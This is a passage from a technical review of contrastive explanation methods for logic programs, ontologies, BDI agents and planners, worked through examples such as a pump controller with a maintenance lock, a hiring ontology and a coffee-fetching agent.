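s(CASP) can explain why something is not the case, using a method that Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) set out in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*. For every rule, it automatically generates opposite rules, called duals, that state when the conclusion does not hold. In an example about eye treatment, a patient should have laser surgery if he is short-sighted, is not short of money and is not getting corrective lenses. The duals list the ways this can fail: he is not short-sighted, or he is but is short of money, or he is short-sighted and has the money but is getting corrective lenses.

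Peter, the patient in the example, is a short-sighted student whose parents are not rich. s(CASP) explains that he should not have surgery because he is short of money. He is also getting corrective lenses, which would be enough to rule out surgery, but to save time the program stops after one reason. This omission matters, as it did in MYCIN, because the answer does not tell Peter what it would take to have surgery. If he came into money, the rules would permit surgery but would equally permit corrective lenses.

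Applied to the pump, s(CASP) would trace the closed bypass back to the lock. Because s(CASP) justifies the whole conclusion, its printout would also include the high pressure, the need for relief and the working valve. The operator would still have to pick out the right reason from the printout.

Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, use the tool to control a drone in a simulated city. It chooses each action in about 1.3 seconds and produces a justification with it. In one test, rubble blocked one of two garden beds, and the drone sprayed only the clear one. The researchers say the justifications let operators understand why the drone chose or skipped an action, but they tested speed and correct behavior without any operators. If no rule suggests a useful action, the drone can take any legal one. The justification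 would then be that the action was legal, which may be just as true of the alternative the operator had in mind.

Some researchers avoid s(CASP) for other reasons. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code and chose xASP to explain the outcomes. They object that s(CASP) copes poorly with large programs and may return an answer even when the rules contradict one another. The second objection doesn't hold for every contradiction, since Arias and colleagues describe a built-in check that catches at least some self-contradictory rules. xclingo would not suit the legal rules either, because it omits negative conditions. Under one rule, a theft by snatching counts as snatch theft unless the thief used violence against the victim, in which case it is robbery, so an explanation from xclingo would leave out the absence of violence that separates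 the two verdicts.

Schedules like Howard's in the nurse example are harder for all these tools. Answer set programs usually express penalties as weak constraints, and Eiter and colleagues found that the only tool supporting these was a debugger for programmers. No method was designed to explain why a solution is the best one. As a workaround, they suggest adding a requirement that the total penalty be lower than the current one, then explaining why no solution can meet it. For Howard, this would show that no roster has a lower penalty, but not why he got the night shift if another roster had the same penalty.

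## Logical methods for finding what separates two outcomes

Most tools for logic programs explain one outcome at a time. To compare two outcomes, an operator has to ask why the system proposed its action, ask separately why it didn't propose the foil, and then work out the difference, which can fail even when both answers are correct.

### Two correct answers that don't add up to a comparison

Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, give an example about job interviews. Their knowledge base contains three rules:

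- A qualified person who has published in a journal gets an interview.
- Anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified.
- Postdocs cannot lead groups.

Alice has published in the journal AIJ, leads a research group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. Under these rules, only Alice gets an interview.

Suppose Bob asks why Alice got an interview and learns, correctly, that she has published in a journal and leads a group. He then asks why he didn't get one, and learns that he would have if AAAI, where he published, were a journal and he had funding. Bob still can't tell whether he fell short because he leads no group or because he has no funding, since there are two ways to qualify and each answer used a different one. A better answer uses the same one for both people by saying that Alice has a journal paper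 and funding, while Bob has neither.

Ordinary explanation tools do not prevent this mismatch. s(CASP), for example, stops at the first reason it finds. A program has to search for the two reasons together to produce a comparison.

### A definition in propositional logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define such a joint search for propositional logic, in which every statement is either true or false and formulas combine statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The program receives descriptions of two cases, S and S′. S has a property φ but not ψ, while S′ has ψ but not φ. The program returns three formulas: θ for S, θ′ for S′, and χ for what they share. The formulas must meet four conditions:

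1. θ and χ are true in S, and together they guarantee φ and rule out ψ.
2. θ′ and χ are true in S′, and together they guarantee ψ and rule out φ.
3. The three formulas are as short as possible in total, counting every occurrence of a statement.
4. If several answers are equally short, χ is as long as possible.

The limit on length makes the two reasons overlap. A statement necessary for both reasons would count twice if it appeared in both θ and θ′, but it counts only once in χ.

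The pump controller makes a small worked example. Let h stand for "the pressure is high", v for "the valve works" and l for "the maintenance lock is on". Rules R1 to R4 then reduce to two formulas:

- The controller shuts the pump if h ∧ (¬v ∨ l).
- The controller opens the bypass if h ∧ v ∧ ¬l.

Today h, v and l are all true, and the controller shut the pump. Last month h and v were true but l was false, and the controller opened the bypass. Explaining the two actions separately takes five statements, since the shortest reason for today's is h ∧ l and the only reason for last month's is h ∧ v ∧ ¬l. The joint search finds an answer with four statements, where θ = l, θ′ = ¬l and χ = h ∧ v. The pressure was high and the valve worked both times, but today the lock is on and last month it was off. This answers what Miller calls a bi-factual question.

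We can also use the definition to compare the two actions in general, without specific cases. The answer is then χ = h, θ = ¬v ∨ l and θ′ = v ∧ ¬l, meaning that whenever the pressure is high, the controller shuts the pump if the valve is broken or the lock is on, and otherwise opens the bypass. A new operator might find this more useful than an explanation of one event.

Usually, though, an operator has only one case and a foil that never happened. The program then has to find the other case itself, and Geibinger and colleagues define two versions of this problem. One looks for the shortest pair of reasons. The other requires θ and χ to describe the actual situation completely, so the answer shows the smallest change to that situation. In the pump example, both versions give the lock as the answer.

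The two versions can differ, however. In the paper's example, a program classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. The version that looks for short reasons also adds a grey wing, which is unnecessary because the bird already has the white body and webbed feet. It does so only because "grey wing" is one statement and "white body and webbed feet" is two. Someone who wants to know what would have to be different should therefore get the smallest change.

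These problems are hard to solve in the worst case. Geibinger and colleagues prove that they are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Solutions to problems in NP, such as sudoku, may be hard to find but are easy to check. For the problems here, even checking a proposed answer is hard, because to confirm that θ and χ guarantee an outcome, a program has to rule out every situation in which they hold and the outcome doesn't. The proof covers the two-case problem and the general comparison, as well as both one-case versions if the description and the answer are plain lists of what is true and false.

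The researchers implemented three of the problems in answer set programming and tested them on small decision trees learned from data. One test shows that an error can arise when a computed result is put into words. A tree had classified an iris as the species versicolor rather than virginica, and the computed formula gave petal width as the difference. The paper's explanation in words uses petal length instead, stating that the flower would have been a virginica if its petals had been longer than 4.75 cm. By the paper's own formulas, that change alone would have left it a versicolor.

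### Comparing two individuals in an ontology

Bob's question belongs to description logics, the languages behind ontologies. An ontology is a structured vocabulary, such as the medical SNOMED CT, that sets out classes of things and the relations between them. To compare Alice with Bob, Koopmann and colleagues replace names with placeholders, so that the same pattern can fit both people:

| Pattern | Alice | Bob | Part of the answer |
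|---|---|---|---|
| x has published at y | True of AIJ | True of AAAI | In common |
| y is a journal | True of AIJ | Missing for AAAI | Difference |
| x has funding from z | True of her funder | Missing for any funder | Difference |

When the pattern is filled in for Alice, its statements must all be true and together be enough to get her an interview, without any unnecessary ones. The same pattern filled in for Bob must also be enough to get him an interview if the missing statements were true.

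The answer also has a part that records contradictions. Suppose that leading a group were the only way to be qualified. Bob would then have to lead one, which the rules forbid because he is a postdoc. Many methods for explaining missing conclusions reject any assumption that contradicts the knowledge base, so they would return nothing useful here. Koopmann and colleagues instead return the assumption together with the stored fact it contradicts: Bob would have got an interview if AAAI were a journal and he led a group, but he can't lead one because he is a postdoc.

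Several such answers usually exist, and the paper considers choosing the one with the smallest difference, the fewest clashes, or the most in common. These criteria can favor different answers. With the original rules, Bob can get either the answer about funding or the one about leading a group, and both list two missing facts. The answer about funding involves no clash, but the one about leading a group has more in common, because Alice's research group counts as a group in both versions of the pattern. Choosing that answer for its extra overlap would not help Bob, because it would point him to the one route that is closed to him.

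The answer also depends on whether the program may use derived facts or only stored ones. Suppose all professors are qualified, and a qualified person who has been nominated gets a job offer. Alice is a nominated professor, while the knowledge base records only that Bob is qualified. With only stored facts, the answer is that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. Bob might conclude that he needs to become a professor. If the program may also use the derived fact that Alice is qualified, the answer is that both are qualified but only Alice has a nomination.

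The amount of computation needed depends on the criterion. If a program has a reasoner that quickly checks what follows from what, it needs only a reasonable number of steps to find a difference from which nothing can be dropped. Avoiding clashes is much harder. The program may have to invent things that the knowledge base doesn't mention, such as a funder for Bob, and in the worst case the number of invented things grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

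The researchers' prototype looks for small differences and uses only stored facts. They tested it with randomly generated questions on 81 knowledge bases of up to 10,000 statements each. It answered about 70% of the questions within a ten-minute limit. An explanation took 2.84 seconds on average in the simpler of two logics and 8.81 seconds in the more expressive one, and the slowest took more than eight minutes. Clashes and common ground were both rare. Answers contained less than half a shared statement on average, though people probably ask about more similar pairs than a random generator picks.

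*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in which a program finds one explanation of why Alice succeeded, replaces her name with Bob's, and checks which of the resulting statements are already true. Alice's and Bob's sides match automatically because they use the same rules. On 41 knowledge bases this took 0.39 seconds on average and never more than 4 seconds. The two sets of tests used different machines and questions, so the figures don't show exactly how much faster the shortcut is. Its drawback is that if Alice qualified in several ways, Bob's answer depends on which one the program happened to find, and he may have been closer to succeeding by another.

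Mahmood and colleagues also show that the shortest answer is not always the best. In hiring terms, suppose a company hires anyone who is qualified, and a degree and a licence together make someone qualified. One explanation for why it hired Alice and not Bob is that Alice has a degree and a licence, which make her qualified, and Bob isn't qualified. Another is that Alice has a degree and a licence and Bob has neither. Both contain four statements by the paper's count, but the second is easier to use because it compares Alice and Bob on the same conditions. The researchers therefore prefer the answer with the fewest statements on one side that have no counterpart on the other. In another of their examples, this rule ranks a matched list of any length above an answer of four statements, so it can select a list that few people would want to read.

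An operator who asks why the controller shut the pump rather than opening the bypass is comparing two outcomes in one situation, whereas the question about Alice and Bob compares two people on one outcome. Mahmood and colleagues also define questions that compare outcomes, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert. Renaming Alice doesn't help with these questions, because the two conclusions may depend on entirely different rules. Even in a very simple description logic, deciding whether such a question has an answer below a given length is NP-complete. The program that took 0.39 seconds handles only comparisons between individuals.

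### Contrast in answer set programs

For answer set programs, Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch published a definition in 2023 that deals directly with one situation and two outcomes. Mallinger (2025), in *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, built a tool that computes it. Besides the program, its answer set, the conclusion to explain and the foil, the user supplies two lists. One contains fixed rules and facts, which the search must leave alone. The other contains assumable facts, which are not in the program but could have been true. The tool then works as follows:

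1. It makes every rule and fact optional unless it is on the fixed list, and lets the solver add assumable facts.
2. It requires the solver to reach the foil and not the original conclusion.
3. It looks for a solution that keeps as much of the program as possible, meaning that nothing it removed could go back in.
4. It finds a smallest set of rules and facts that leads to the original conclusion, and another that leads to the foil in the changed program.
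5. It deletes everything that the two sets share and everything on the fixed list.

The answer consists of what supports the original conclusion, what would support the foil, and what the solver had to remove. In the standard example, a program labels a bird with dark wings as a crow, but the user expected a magpie, which has white wings. Feathers, beak and shape support both labels, so the last step leaves them out. The answer is then that the bird has dark wings, that a magpie would have white wings, and that the solver had to remove the fact about dark wings.

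In the pump example, suppose the fixed list contains the four rules, the high pressure and the working valve, and nothing is assumable. The solver can then reach "open the bypass" only by removing the fact that the lock is on. The first two parts of the answer are empty, and the third contains that fact, which is what the operator needs.

The result depends heavily on the lists. If "the bypass is available" were also assumable, the solver could add that fact and keep the whole program, including the lock. Since the definition favors keeping as much of the program as possible, the explanation would leave out the lock. The operator would learn only that the controller would have opened the bypass if it had been available.

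The method can identify a rule that prevented the foil. Eiter and colleagues extend their donkey example with a rule that no donkey over 21 may be a musician. The donkey is 25, and the explanation of why someone sells it rather than letting it perform includes this age limit as the rule to remove. In the original example, which has no age limit, both outcomes were consistent with the rules. By the same definition, the solver would not have to remove anything, and the user could see that no rule had prevented the foil. s(CASP) gave only a circular justification in the original example.

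Mallinger measured the tool's speed on the chess puzzle of placing queens on a board so that none attacks another. The question was why a queen could not stand on a particular square, and the answer was that another queen already occupied the row. Finding this answer took 0.04 seconds on a board with 4 rows and 26.8 seconds on a board with 31, not counting the time to write out the rules for every square. Ordinary solvers shorten that step by discarding rules that cannot affect the result, but Mallinger could not do this because a discarded rule may be the one that leads to the foil.

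The tool doesn't accept rules that count or add up quantities, which many schedules need. The definition also ignores penalties. For Howard's roster, it could show that the rules allowed a night off, but not whether the resulting roster would have been worse.

### The smallest change to the stored facts

When only the facts are in question and the rules stay as they are, a simpler search will do. The program changes one stored fact, reruns the rules and checks whether they now lead to the foil. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on. The pump has three stored facts, so one round is enough:

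| Change to the present situation | What the controller would do |
|---|---|
| The pressure is normal | Nothing |
| The valve is broken | Shut the pump |
| The maintenance lock is off | Open the bypass |

The operator who wanted the bypass is told that the maintenance lock is on, and that the controller would have opened the bypass if the lock were off. The same table also covers a foil that MYCIN's method could not handle, leaving the pump running, because the controller would have done that at normal pressure.

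The search also finds obstacles that a trace can miss. If the lock were on and the valve were also broken, no single change would open the bypass, so the search would try pairs of changes and report both obstacles.

Trying every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. A knowledge base with 1,000 facts that could be true or false has 1,000 single changes, 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. A solver can skip most of these by working out which facts are relevant to the foil. Geibinger and colleagues prove that their smallest-change version always returns the fewest possible changes if the description specifies whether each statement is true or false.

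Choosing the fewest changes is a fragile standard, however, because the count depends on how the facts are recorded. Suppose the pump's builders add a rule that the bypass is also available if its valve works and a supervisor has authorized its use. Removing the lock and authorizing the bypass now each take one change, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. If the builders had instead recorded the lock as three separate facts (a padlock, a warning tag and an open work permit), each of which blocks the bypass, removing it would take three changes and authorization would still take one. A program that returned only the smallest change would then omit the lock, although nothing about the plant had changed.

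One remedy is to return every set of changes from which nothing can be dropped, whatever its size. Planners do the same with goals, where such a set is called a correction. The operator would then see both the lock and the missing authorization. In a large system there may be too many sets to show, and someone still has to decide which to show first.

### A counterfactual is not advice

"Without the lock, the controller would have opened the bypass" correctly answers why the controller didn't open it. But an operator in a hurry may take this as a suggestion to remove the lock, which could injure a technician with a hand in the pipe. Čyras and colleagues distinguish such answers from actionable explanations, which tell people how to get a better outcome, and found that methods for reasoning systems seldom offered them. An answer that gives the smallest change needed for a different outcome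 can be mistaken for an actionable explanation because it reads like an instruction.

In Mallinger's tool, putting the lock on the fixed list stops the search from changing it. But then no permitted change leads to the bypass, so the tool shows an error message instead of an explanation. Under the definition, fixed items count as knowledge the user already has, so the answer would omit the lock anyway. This makes sense for definitions, but not for a lock that the operator may never have heard of.

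So a system needs to distinguish what the operator already knows from what nobody should change. It can leave out the first, but it should still give the second as the reason and add that it is not open to change. Koopmann and colleagues' treatment of clashes comes close to this. Bob learns both that he would need to lead a group and that a postdoc can't lead one. Similarly, the pump controller could answer that it would open the bypass only with the lock off, and that the lock must stay on while technicians are at work.

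Changing facts one at a time causes another problem, because some facts depend on others. A search that only switches the lock off describes a plant in which technicians are still working on an unlocked bypass. The builders can prevent this by writing the dependence as a rule, for example that the lock is on whenever a technician is signed in at the bypass. The system then infers the lock's state instead of storing it as a fact, so the search can't switch the lock off directly. The smallest change becomes "no technician is signed in", and an operator who hears this knows to call the technician before touching the lock.

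## Explaining why an agent chose one action over another in its goal tree

The pump controller opens the bypass whenever its rules allow, so if the bypass stays closed, a failed condition explains why. Other systems choose between actions that are all possible, so explanations of their choices must also include the system's preferences. The method Winikoff published in 2026 covers both cases for BDI agents, which are programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions.

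### Beliefs, goals and plans

A BDI agent's beliefs are the statements it stores about the world. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) points out that these may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the states it is supposed to bring about, and an intention is usually a plan it has selected and started to carry out. Programmers often treat desires and goals as the same thing. For example, the robots in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) adopt every desire as a goal immediately.

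The programmer gives a BDI agent a library of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. The agent picks a ready-made plan for each goal as it comes up, then picks further plans for the subgoals, whereas a planner searches for a new sequence of actions.

A goal-plan tree shows all the choices an agent might face. The actions are at the bottom, each with its preconditions and effects. Every other node is a goal, and its type determines what the agent does with the options or steps directly below it:

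| Node type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Everything below, in any order |
| seq | Everything below, in a fixed order |
| one | Any one option whose condition holds |
| sone | The first option, in a fixed order, whose condition holds |
| xone | One option, where no two conditions can hold at once |

The first two types are "do all" nodes and the other three are "choose one" nodes. Winikoff's main example is a tree for getting coffee, which comes from earlier work by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*:

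- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available: get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get the coffee.
    - **Get a staff card** (choose one): take your own card if you have one, or a colleague's if a colleague is available.
  - **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office: go to the office, get a coffee pod, get the coffee.
  - **Shop coffee**, if you have money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee.

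### Listing everything that explains the action

Winikoff's program first collects everything that explains the action, regardless of the foil. It uses desires, beliefs and valuings, three kinds of reason that the psychologist Bertram Malle found in people's explanations of their own behaviour. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, which the program represents as a preference for one option over another.

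Suppose the agent took its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. It could also have used a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The program collects the factors as follows:

- **Desires:** It lists the goals above the action in the tree. It skips "choose one" goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
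- **Beliefs:** It lists the conditions that allowed the agent to reach and perform the action, including the preconditions of earlier actions. It leaves out any precondition that an earlier step in a fixed sequence brought about. It also lists the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Valuings:** Wherever another option was available and the agent did not take it, the program records that the agent preferred the one it took.

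The result is six factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop.

Such an answer gives the agent's own beliefs, so a questioner who knows that Ann was in her office can spot the mistake. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a dialogue for finding such differences between the agent's beliefs and the questioner's.

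The preferences may tell the questioner very little, because the basic version of the program infers them from the choice itself. "I preferred my own card" then means only "I could have used either card and used mine". *Why Bad Coffee?* avoids this by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance. The agent can then explain that it chose the kitchen, despite the worse coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. Winikoff notes that the same labels would work in the contrastive version.

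### Filtering out what applies to the foil as well

Now suppose the question is, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full list. Let X be the action, F the foil, A(X) and A(F) the sets of goals above each of them in the tree, and c the lowest goal they share. The agent's choice between X and F happened at c. The filter then works like this:

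- **Desires:** Keep only goals that are in A(X) but not in A(F).
- **Beliefs about what made X possible:** Keep the preconditions of X, the condition on X itself, and the conditions on goals that are in A(X) but not in A(F). Drop the preconditions of earlier actions.
- **Beliefs about what ruled out other options:** Keep those from choices made at c, or at goals that are in A(X) but not in A(F).
- **Valuings:** Apply the same test as for options that were ruled out.

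In the coffee example, c is "get a staff card", and two of the six factors remain:

| Factor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | This is a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card the agent uses |
| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | This affected the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
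| The agent preferred the kitchen to the shop | Dropped | This also affected the earlier choice |
| The agent had its own card | Kept | This is a condition for taking that card |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | This decided between the two cards |

The agent would therefore answer that it had its own card and preferred using it to using a colleague's.

Winikoff leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions because he assumes, based on Grice's maxims, that someone who asks about X has accepted everything the agent did before X. Otherwise they would have asked about an earlier action. This is reasonable for an operator who has watched from the start, but it may not hold for one who arrives later. If an operator arrives as the agent is walking to the kitchen and asks why it didn't go to the shop, the answer would mention that a staff card was available but not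 that the agent had its own, because having its own card was a precondition of an earlier step.

The filter has an extra rule for sone nodes, where the agent tries options in order. This rule keeps the failed conditions of the foil and of any options between the foil and the chosen action. Options before the foil don't affect the choice between the two.

The pump example fits this pattern. The goal is to relieve the pressure, by opening the bypass if it is available and otherwise by shutting the pump. If the operator asks why the controller didn't open the bypass, the filter returns only that the bypass was unavailable. This is correct, but it leaves out the maintenance lock because R4, the rule that makes the bypass unavailable, isn't part of the tree. If the programmer wrote R4's condition into the tree as "the valve works and no lock is on", the method would report that this condition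 had failed, but not which half. To identify the lock, the system would still need the trace or a search for the smallest change.

### Valid foils and unstated ones

Winikoff calls a foil valid if the agent could have done it in place of the action but did not. Checking this exactly would mean exploring other ways the run could have gone, so the program checks the shape of the tree instead. The lowest goal shared by the action and the foil must be a "choose one" node, and each of the two actions must be able to come first in its own branch.

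By this test, the valid foils for taking your own card are taking a colleague's card, going to Ann's office, and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent has to go there first.

The test does not depend on whether a foil's conditions held, so going to Ann's office is a valid foil even though she was out. This is useful because the questioner may not know that she was out, just as the pump operator may not know about the lock. But the foil must be an action in the tree, so "leave the pump running" is valid only if the programmer includes it as an option.

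If the questioner does not state a foil, the program finds the answer for every valid foil and returns the union of those answers. This avoids guessing which foil the questioner meant, but it can undo all the shortening that a single foil provides. For "Why did you get your own card?", the union contains all six factors.

The filter has nothing to remove because going to the office and going to the shop branch off at the top of the tree. Even if someone asks why the agent did not go to Ann's office, the formula keeps all six factors, including the preference for the kitchen over the shop, which has nothing to do with the office. At a node where the options have no order, the formula keeps factors about every option, not just the foil. A later paper, *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026), describes a stricter filter that keeps only the failed conditions and preferences concerning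 alternatives relevant to the foil.

The definition also doesn't cover actions in the middle of a sequence. For example, "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has no valid foils, because the agent always gets a card first. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty answer, so a working system would need to fall back on the full list.

### How much shorter the answers are

A contrastive answer is never longer than the full one, since the filter only removes factors. To measure how much it removes, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. "Choose one" levels alternated with "do all" levels, and each goal had between two and five nodes below it. Each node below the top had a 50% chance of being an action, except at the maximum depth of five, where every node was an action. Winikoff excluded trees with fewer than 20 nodes. These settings roughly matched a 22-node tree from an earlier study.

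For every action in every tree, the program generated a run of the agent that included the action, marking conditions as true or false as needed. It then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil. When full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same as the full answers grew. Contrastive answers were also considerably shorter than full answers on two trees from a competition for agent software, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

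This makes sense because the full answer gains factors from every goal above the action and from earlier actions, while the filter limits the contrastive answer to those from the point where the two branches separate. An existing tree generator would have hidden some of the variation, because its trees were so regular that every contrastive answer for a given tree had the same length.

The test is good evidence that the method keeps answers short in large trees. But it measured only length, and a short answer may leave out what the person wanted to know.

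### When the filter removes the reason the person needed

In one scenario Winikoff wrote for an experiment with people, a robot making pancakes uses a spatula to flip one. The full answer to why it does this is that the first side is ready, the robot wants to cook and make pancakes, and it has a spatula. The contrastive answer is just "I did this because I have a spatula."

The foil for that answer was flipping the pancake by tossing it. The filter correctly removed the fact that the first side was ready, since the pancake has to be ready either way. But someone watching would probably wonder why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting, and for them that fact is the whole explanation. Because the answer does not name the foil, they cannot tell that the robot has answered a different question.

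Another scenario seems to have the same problem. A search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it moves towards a charging station. The contrastive answer is that the drone moved instead of charging because it was not at the charging station. A rescuer would more likely want to know why the drone had stopped guiding them, and the answer leaves out the low battery. In both scenarios, participants preferred the full answer. Winikoff suggests that the mismatched foil is a plausible reason for this preference in the pancake case, and it fits the drone case at least as well.

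Combining the answers for all valid foils would help only if the tree contained the right alternative. For example, if the pancake robot had no "wait" option and every other valid foil also required the first side to be ready, the combined answer would still leave out that reason. Winikoff advises having users state the foil.

Very short answers, such as the pancake answer with its single belief, may be a problem in themselves. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a survey about a phone assistant in which people preferred an answer combining beliefs with preferences to answers that gave only one or the other.

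### Using the record of an actual run

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent could do, but a real agent may repeat an action many times or try something that fails. In one case in *Why Bad Coffee?*, the agent goes to Ann's office, finds that she has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop. The paper's full explanation includes the failed attempt. Winikoff's contrastive version has no factor for failed attempts, although someone who asks "Why the shop and not the office?" needs to know that the agent tried the office first.

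*AgentSpeaX* attaches a time to every factor and takes the factors from a record of the actual run. Its test case is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at step 2, the program reports, among other things, that there was garbage at the robot's location at step 2 but not at step 1. A tree without times could not distinguish the two checks. The researchers translated the robot's record into the program's format by hand, so the test shows that the method can compute an answer but not that it works automatically on a running agent.

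Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, use the record to find out when the foil became impossible. In their example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Their program takes four steps:

1. It finds the plan that led the robot to order beer.
2. It finds a plan that includes getting beer from the fridge. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the first plan.
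3. It lists the conditions that the second plan requires and the first does not.
4. For each condition that failed, it searches backwards through the record for the last event that made it false.

The program finds that the robot deleted its belief that there was beer in the fridge, which led it to choose the ordering plan. According to Davies and Esfandiari, Winikoff's filter would also give the lack of beer as the reason, but would not report the deletion. It would help the pump operator to know when the maintenance lock went on, because that might show whether the technicians had only just started. However, *Ex-Plan* needs a record of every change to a condition. The controller derives the bypass's availability from R4, so *Ex-Plan* would miss the change in it unless the programmer also recorded derived conclusions. *AgentSpeaX* can trace some simple rules back to stored beliefs, but not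 rules that depend on something being absent, such as R4, which requires that there be no lock.

Both programs have trouble explaining a choice when the foil was also possible. Jason, the agent language that *AgentSpeaX* works with, tries plans in the order the programmer wrote them and uses the first one whose condition holds. If the foil's plan came later in the list and its condition also held, the choice came from that order rather than from a failed condition, and there may be no recorded preference to cite. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that *Ex-Plan* can explain why a foil was blocked, but not always why the agent chose one available plan over another.

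## Imposing the operator's alternative and comparing the results

When the proposed action and the foil were both possible, no failed condition explains the choice between them. A system with a solver can explain it another way, by forcing the foil and seeing what happens:

1. Turn the foil into a constraint, such as "the plan must include this action".
2. Add the constraint to the original problem and run the same solver again. The result is the hypothetical plan.
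3. Compare the hypothetical plan with the original.

If the hypothetical plan takes longer or costs more, that answers the operator's question. If it is as good or better, the operator may have found an improvement. The method needs no trace because it doesn't depend on how the solver reached its first plan.

### Choosing what to impose

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes an early version called XAI-Plan. The user selects an action in the plan, and the program lists the other actions whose preconditions hold at that point in the plan. The user picks one, and the planner builds a new plan around it. The list leaves out blocked actions, such as opening the locked bypass.

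Their main example shows how easily a program can impose the wrong thing. Two drivers with two trucks have to deliver two packages to different places. The planner puts one package in each truck, and the plan ends at time 62. The user would rather keep one truck in reserve, so they tell the program to load the first package into the truck that already holds the second. XAI-Plan can plan again in four ways:

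| How the planner starts again | Result |
|---|---|
| From the beginning, with the user's action required at some point | The packages swap trucks, and the plan still uses both |
| From the beginning, with the action required within a set period | The same plan |
| From the moment after the user's action | One truck delivers both packages, ending at time 104 |
| Separately for the parts before and after the action | One truck delivers both, and the spare driver never boards |

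The first two plans include the action the user asked for but don't achieve what the user wanted from it. Planning from the moment after the action works here, but it keeps everything that happened earlier. In another version of the example, one driver starts far from the trucks. The deliveries wait while this driver walks for 60 units of time to reach the truck, although the other driver is already there and could make them, and the plan ends at time 186. Planning the two parts separately removes the walk, and the plan ends at 104.

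Even that approach can fail if the reason for the user's suggestion lies in a later part of the plan, since the planner also replaces that part. Borgo and colleagues leave open how a program could tell which circumstances matter. In this example, I think the problem is that the user wanted a plan with only one truck, which no single action expresses but a constraint on the number of trucks would have.

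### Turning questions into planning problems

Krarup and colleagues, including two of XAI-Plan's authors, went further and wrote a translation for each of their seven question forms. Each translation rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can only produce plans that satisfy the foil. The main device is an extra fact that records whether an action has happened. To require an action, the program adds the fact "this action has happened", which only that action can make true, and includes it in the goal. To ban an action, the program adds the fact "this action has not happened", which is true at the start and which the action would make false, and includes that in the goal.

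In a warehouse, the robots Tom and Jerry have to bring pallet 1 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 to shelf 1. Someone has to set up a shelf before a robot can unload there. The original plan takes 20 minutes.

| Foil | How the program imposes it | Hypothetical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6 | Require the action | 23.5 minutes |
| Tom doesn't drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | Ban the action | 23.5 minutes |
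| Tom loads pallet 2 instead of setting up shelf 6 | Keep the plan up to that point, carry out the foil, and plan again from there | None exists |
| Jerry unloads pallet 2 before pallet 1 | Let the second action happen only after the first has made an extra fact true | 27.5 minutes |
| Jerry unloads pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13 | Allow the action only while an extra fact holds, from minute 11 to minute 13 | 23.5 minutes |
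| Jerry unloads pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13, and perhaps at other times | Require a copy of the action that is possible only in that period | None exists |
| Tom sets up shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later | Require the action and allow it only from then on | 27.5 minutes |

The program checks each hypothetical plan against the original problem, then shows the hypothetical and original plans side by side with their costs. Colors mark actions that are new, missing or at a different time.

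This comparison shows how much worse the foil would make the plan but often leaves the user to work out why. For example, the plan takes 3.5 minutes longer without the drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2. This is because Tom is standing at shelf 1, where Jerry needs to deliver pallet 2, so Tom has to make the delivery instead. Krarup and colleagues explain this in the paper, but a user of the program would have to find the reason in 13 lines of robot movements.

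The planner may also satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. When the program allowed Jerry to unload pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13, the planner gave the job to Tom instead. When a question required Tom to set up shelf 4, which nobody needed, Tom set it up and then continued much as before, and the plan took 23 minutes in total.

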